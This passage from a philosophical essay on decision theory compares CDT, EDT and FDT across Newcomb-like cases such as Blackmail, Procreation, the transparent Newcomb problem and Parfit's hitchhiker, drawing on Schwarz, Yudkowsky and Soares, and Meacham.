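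Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) leaves more room for a decision. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later acts on it because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. If she resolved on Monday to leave the thousand, she has a reason on Wednesday that Schwarz's automaton lacks. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem on similar grounds. They argue that a rational person's states of mind cohere over time, and they compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. A follower of CDT will reply that if a golfer is unexpectedly offered a thousand dollars to stop his swing after the ball has gone, he should stop if he can. The comparison works better if he expects the offer, since planning to stop might spoil his shot, but that only explains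 why he should want to be someone who follows through.

Resolute choice doesn't reach Donald anyway, because he never made a plan. The threat took him by surprise, and nothing in Schwarz's description of the transparent Newcomb problem says that the participants had any warning either. Someone who thinks they should refuse and one-box all the same needs a rule that tells people to carry out plans they would have made. Meacham constructs one and calls it cohesive decision theory. It ranks strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, by

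$$CoEU(s) = \sum_{w} P_0(w : s)\, U_0(w),$$

where $P_0(w : s)$ is the initial probability of the possible world $w$ on the supposition that she follows strategy $s$, and $U_0(w)$ is the initial utility of that world. She should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem she is in. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the rule has a version for each theory. Meacham suggests taking the initial probabilities to be the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all.

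Several people asked him why an agent should care what seemed reasonable by her initial probabilities. He answered that this objection begs the question if it assumes that reasonable acts are those with the highest expected utility by her current probabilities. He thinks we are justified in believing a cohesive theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This answers the objection, but it won't persuade anyone who finds it intuitive that Donald should pay.

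Following the plan with the highest causal expected utility can also leave you poorer than choosing one step at a time. Schwarz describes a choice between two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box with $7 in it. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and you may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two you would take, and she has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. Suppose you have no idea which you would take. Evaluated causally, the plan "go right and take black" is worth $5, since there is an even chance that the money is in the white box. "Go right and take white" is also worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But someone who chooses one step at a time would go right, take the box the psychologist expected them to take, and get $10.

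The precommitment argument applies to Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem only if the agent could have bound herself before the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born. A follower of CDT then never has a reason to bind herself, so the argument's first premise is false, although two-boxers still end up poorer. Procreation is always like this, because the father chose before his child existed.

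Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument gets its "teeth" from the argument from utility, their version of the why-rich argument, because binding yourself is worth the trouble only if it gets you more of what you want. So someone who rejects the inference from being poorer to being wrong has little reason to accept the second premise.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This defence of CDT is worth avoiding. Meacham replies that it amounts to saying that the agents would be all right in some other situation. The argument about what causes the prediction doesn't depend on this principle, because on that argument two-boxing is the right choice for the agent who can't bind herself.

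### Binding yourself just in case

You could also resolve now to one-box in any Newcomb problem you meet, without being warned that one is coming. Schwarz reports that Wolfgang Spohn endorsed this in 2011. The resolution appears to have no downside, since it seems to matter only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers do better.

Schwarz objects that a disposition to one-box matters in other cases too. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she has worked out that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if she has worked out that you would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge case. If the demon never errs, people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000 and people who would one-box get $1,000. A one-boxing disposition therefore costs you $1,000,000 in the Revenge case and gains you $999,000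 in the original. Resolving to one-box pays only if you are at least slightly more likely to face the original, and Schwarz sees no reason to assume that you are.

The Revenge demon responds to what people would do in a different problem, so FDT's defenders don't count her contest as fair. But an agent who is deciding what kind of person to be has to take unfair contests into account too. Someone who follows the version of FDT that selects whole policies could do this, though she should then presumably two-box in Newcomb's problem if she thought the Revenge demon more common.

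A commenter on Schwarz's post argued in 2023 that we have good reason to become trustworthy, because people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character, and hardly anyone rewards us for being the sort of person who would abuse trust. Schwarz replied that Newcomb-like problems seem common only if we assume that people care about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and those concerns change the problem they face.

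### A theory that advises its own replacement

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. If a follower of CDT can rewrite her decision procedure, CDT tells her to stop using it in future problems of this kind.

This argument has an advantage over the why-rich argument because it relies on CDT's own formula. A follower of CDT can refuse to count the people who never received a threat, but she can't reject CDT's estimate of what rewriting herself would achieve.

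Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess, in 2004, and Joyce, in a conversation in 2015, accepted the result and held that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. CDT doesn't contradict itself if it recommends rewriting yourself before the demon's examination but not choosing the same way afterwards, because only the rewriting changes what the demon finds. Similarly, a theory can recommend that Parfit's father take the drug without recommending what he does under its influence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses, which is a decision about how to use a word. They also say that CDT deserves credit for recognising its own flaws, but a follower of CDT rewrites herself because she thinks somebody is about to reward people for choosing badly, not because she thinks CDT is flawed.

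CDT also doesn't advise her to adopt FDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, it tells her to keep using CDT in any Newcomb-like problem that is already under way. Suppose one demon examined her at eleven, she rewrites herself at noon, and another demon will examine her at one. The procedure CDT recommends installing takes both boxes from the first demon and one box from the second, though the boxes may look exactly alike. FDT recommends taking one box from each. So even if CDT is disqualified because it doesn't endorse itself, we still have no argument for FDT's advice about the first demon.

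No theory endorses itself in every situation. Meacham discusses this in terms introduced by Brian Skyrms, who asked in 1982 which decision rules would recommend themselves for a whole sequence of problems. Suppose you know that a coin landed heads and that you will forget this before someone offers you a bet on it. Any sensible rule would now favor always betting on heads, whatever it will recommend when you are offered the bet. Similar exceptions arise if you expect your desires to change or your resolve to fail. FDT also fails to endorse itself if a mind reader is about to reward everyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", because FDT would then recommend switching to that theory.

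Meacham finds that neither EDT nor CDT always recommends itself, even to agents who don't expect to forget anything, change their desires or break the rule they adopt. EDT fails in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent would expect to do better with a rule of always taking one box. His example for CDT, which comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, doesn't involve a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first worth ½ to Eve, the second ¼ and so on, and offers them to her one after another within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had almost 1 if she had taken the first hundred and stopped.

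Satan's Apple is a real difficulty for CDT, but EDT has the same one, and it depends on an infinite series of choices, which none of our three problems involves. In Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem, CDT recommends changing yourself only if you can do it before the prediction. In Procreation, CDT never recommends changing yourself, because no change in the child would affect whether her father had her.

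### Should a rational agent ever avoid information?

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. It is a commonplace in economics, they say, that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Suppose you can find out which of the propositions $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ is true before you choose an act. The proof compares choosing straight away with learning first:

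$$\max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(a \mid E_k)\ \le\ \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_k).$$

On the left, you have to pick one act for all the answers. On the right, you can pick the best act for each answer, as when you taste both sandwiches before ordering, so you can't do worse.

They direct the point at EDT. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold so as not to see whether the right-hand box is full. Whether it also counts against CDT depends on what the demon foresaw. Take Newcomb with Looking again, in which the right-hand box is opaque and you may look inside before choosing. If the demon didn't foresee this, her prediction concerns what you would do without looking. If she did foresee it, she has allowed for how you would respond to what you saw, as in a case that Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Newcomb Revelation. With a demon who is right 99 per cent of the time,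 the average payoffs are as follows:

| | EDT, without looking | EDT, after looking | CDT, without looking | CDT, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon didn't foresee the look | $990,000 | $991,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Demon foresaw the look | $990,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

A follower of EDT gains by looking if the demon didn't foresee that she would, because the box is probably full and she can now take the thousand as well. Looking harms her only if the demon foresaw it. A follower of CDT is indifferent to looking in either case, and would be even if she had to decide before the demon's examination whether the boxes would be transparent. The argument therefore doesn't count against CDT in the transparent Newcomb problem.

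This argument does have some force in Blackmail. Suppose that in Mechanical Blackmail you can seal your letterbox before the blackmailer makes her prediction, and she will know that you have. You can't respond to a letter you never read, so sealing the letterbox commits you to not paying and lowers your average loss from $1,000 to $900. If you follow CDT, you would therefore pay up to $100 to avoid finding out whether anyone is threatening you. Once a letter may already have arrived, though, you would open it, since reading it could save you $999,000. A follower of FDT doesn't need the seal, because she would refuse to pay anyway.

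But this preference doesn't conflict with Good's proof. The proof assumes that learning something won't affect the events your payoff depends on, and sealing the letterbox changes what the blackmailer does. In games with several players, it is common for someone to do worse because the others know how well informed she is.

In Schwarz's case Rain, a predictor rewards people for not looking out of the window. If she predicted that you wouldn't look, she put $2 in a white box. Otherwise she put $1 in a black one. The boxes contain nothing else, and you may take one. You think it equally likely that she made either prediction. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 to you on average. If you do look, you will infer that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents on average by the probabilities you assign now. So CDT tells you not to look. FDT favors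 not looking even more strongly, because supposing your procedure tells you not to look, the $2 is very probably there. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of FDT never assign negative value to information. That can be true only if we exclude cases like this one, in which the act of looking itself lowers your expected payoff.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about them. Someone who saw what she did offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90 per cent sure that the note is right. You can expect the whole dollar if you leave the note unread, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then take the box it names. Declining to read it seems sensible. An agent who sometimes avoids information isn't necessarily making a mistake, so the sealed letterbox is weak evidence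 against CDT. The question of avoiding information doesn't arise in Procreation, because the child can't avoid learning that she exists.

Defenders of CDT also have an argument from information. In Newcomb's original problem, a friend who had looked inside the opaque box and wanted you to have as much money as possible would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. You already know this, so it seems you should follow her advice. When the boxes are transparent, you don't need the friend, because you can see the contents yourself. FDT's defenders will reply with the why-rich argument again, that people who would take such advice usually find the box empty.

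### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver comes by. She will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

A follower of CDT who has reached the city gains nothing by paying, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this in the desert, so he can't honestly say that he would pay, and the driver leaves him there. EDT does no better, because to an agent who already knows he is safe in the city, paying is only bad news, that he has lost $1,000. A follower of FDT would pay in the city, so he can honestly say so in the desert, and he usually lives.

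Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is precisely equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem:

| Transparent Newcomb problem | Payoff | Hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full, take only that box | $1,000,000 | Rescued, pay | −$1,000 |
| Box full, take both | $1,001,000 | Rescued, don't pay | $0 |
| Box empty, take both | $1,000 | Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Every payoff on the right is $1,001,000 less than the one beside it, and subtracting the same amount from all the outcomes doesn't affect what any of the theories recommends. At 99 per cent accuracy, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990 and people who would refuse lose an average of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in the Newcomb problem. The match depends on Drescher's version of the demon's rule, since the driver wants to know only what the agent would do if he reached the city.

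Many people think that the agent in Parfit's Hitchhiker should pay the driver. If that problem really is equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem, they should also think that he should leave the thousand dollars behind when he sees a full box. This is the best of these arguments against CDT because it starts from a judgment that many two-boxers may share, rather than from a theory about success.

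A follower of CDT can reject that judgment. Someone who cares only about money and survival, and is already safe in the city, has no reason to hand over $1,000. This may sound shocking because we find it shocking that someone would care about nothing else.

She can also accept the judgment and deny that the problems are equivalent. The agent promised to pay the driver, who saved his life and could use the money, whereas the participant promised the demon nothing and owes her nothing. If breaking his word would be worse for the agent than losing $1,000, CDT requires him to pay. He can then truthfully say in the desert that he will pay, and the driver will probably take him. This is like Donald's pride, except that wanting to keep your promises is much more common than being willing to face ruin over a dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays the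 person who saved him.

CDT's critics can reply that they have stipulated that the payoffs include everything the agent cares about, but readers may not be able to set aside their sense of fair dealing. We can check by removing the promise to pay the driver. Suppose a driverless rescue vehicle scans people in the desert and picks up only those who it predicts will burn $1,000 once they are safe. Nobody asks the agent for anything, and nobody gets the money. The payoffs are the same as before, but it is much less obvious that he should burn the money once he is safe. Anyone who would pay the driver but not burn the money is responding to the promise, or to gratitude, and isn't committed to one-boxing, while anyone who would do both should also one-box.

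The parity argument doesn't carry over directly to the other two problems. Paying the driver gives up $1,000 for a disposition that protects $1,000,000, while refusing in Mechanical Blackmail gives up $999,000 for one that protects $1,000. Even FDT would recommend paying a blackmailer who was only as accurate as the driver. Extending the argument from the hitchhiker to Blackmail requires the general principle that people should act on the disposition with the best average outcome, and the judgment about paying the driver is only one piece of evidence for that principle. The argument applies even less directly to Procreation, because the father wasn't trying to predict his child.

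### Intuition and the burden of proof

Schwarz expects most people to side with CDT about Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent Newcomb problem, and he thinks a counter-intuitive verdict needs a better argument than an intuitive one. Unlike the arguments above, this appeal to intuition covers all three problems and doesn't depend on who ends up richer.

Schwarz called it insane not to pay a blackmailer $1, but admitted that this was "not much of an objection", since neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises. He also says that standard theories are supported by general arguments, such as Joyce's theorem about expected utility, and not just by intuitions about cases. But the theorem doesn't settle whether Donald should pay. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act, which is what CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about.

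Nobody in this exchange cites a survey about any of the three problems. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that two-boxing is the most common view of the transparent Newcomb problem and that they find it somewhat appealing themselves, so they seem to agree with Schwarz about what people think of that case. Many of Schwarz's one-boxing students extended their reasoning to transparent boxes, but this is only weak evidence against him, since they had already chosen one box and he had discussed the case with them. A survey about Newcomb's original problem wouldn't settle what people think about the transparent version either, because a follower of EDT takes one box in the original and both when the boxes are transparent.

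Yudkowsky and Soares question how reliable these intuitions are, since many people would pay the driver but also take both boxes. They suggest this is because dying in the desert stands out in one story and the money in the box stands out in the other, or because only the hitchhiker story has a moral side. They find it hard to trust intuitions that depend so much on framing.

This weakens the parity argument as much as it weakens Schwarz's case. The parity argument relies on the intuition that the agent should pay the driver, and that intuition is unreliable too if framing makes our intuitions about such cases unreliable. FDT's defenders can still say that the two judgments conflict and that we must give one up. But they need another reason to give up the judgment about the boxes rather than the one about the driver, and the reason they offer is that one-boxers get more utility.

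In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein also rely on intuition. They set Newcomb's problem aside because philosophers disagree about it, and turn to cases that produce "more univocal intuitive verdicts", which they treat as evidence for deciding between theories. They reject EDT largely because it recommends paying in XOR Blackmail. They admit that some readers may be tempted to pay, but hope the temptation will fade once those readers have seen FDT's analysis. A defender of CDT could likewise hope that the temptation to one-box will fade once readers have seen CDT's analysis.

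If clear verdicts about cases count against EDT, they should also count against FDT, though how much they count depends on the case. In Blackmail, we are confident that Donald should pay partly because we think of ordinary blackmailers, whom followers of FDT would also pay. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the million dollars and the demon's odd behaviour may distort our judgment in either direction. The verdict in Procreation is the hardest to explain away, because it doesn't depend on a tiny chance of error or an enormous prize, and few people would think that someone should make herself miserable because her father might have reasoned as she does.
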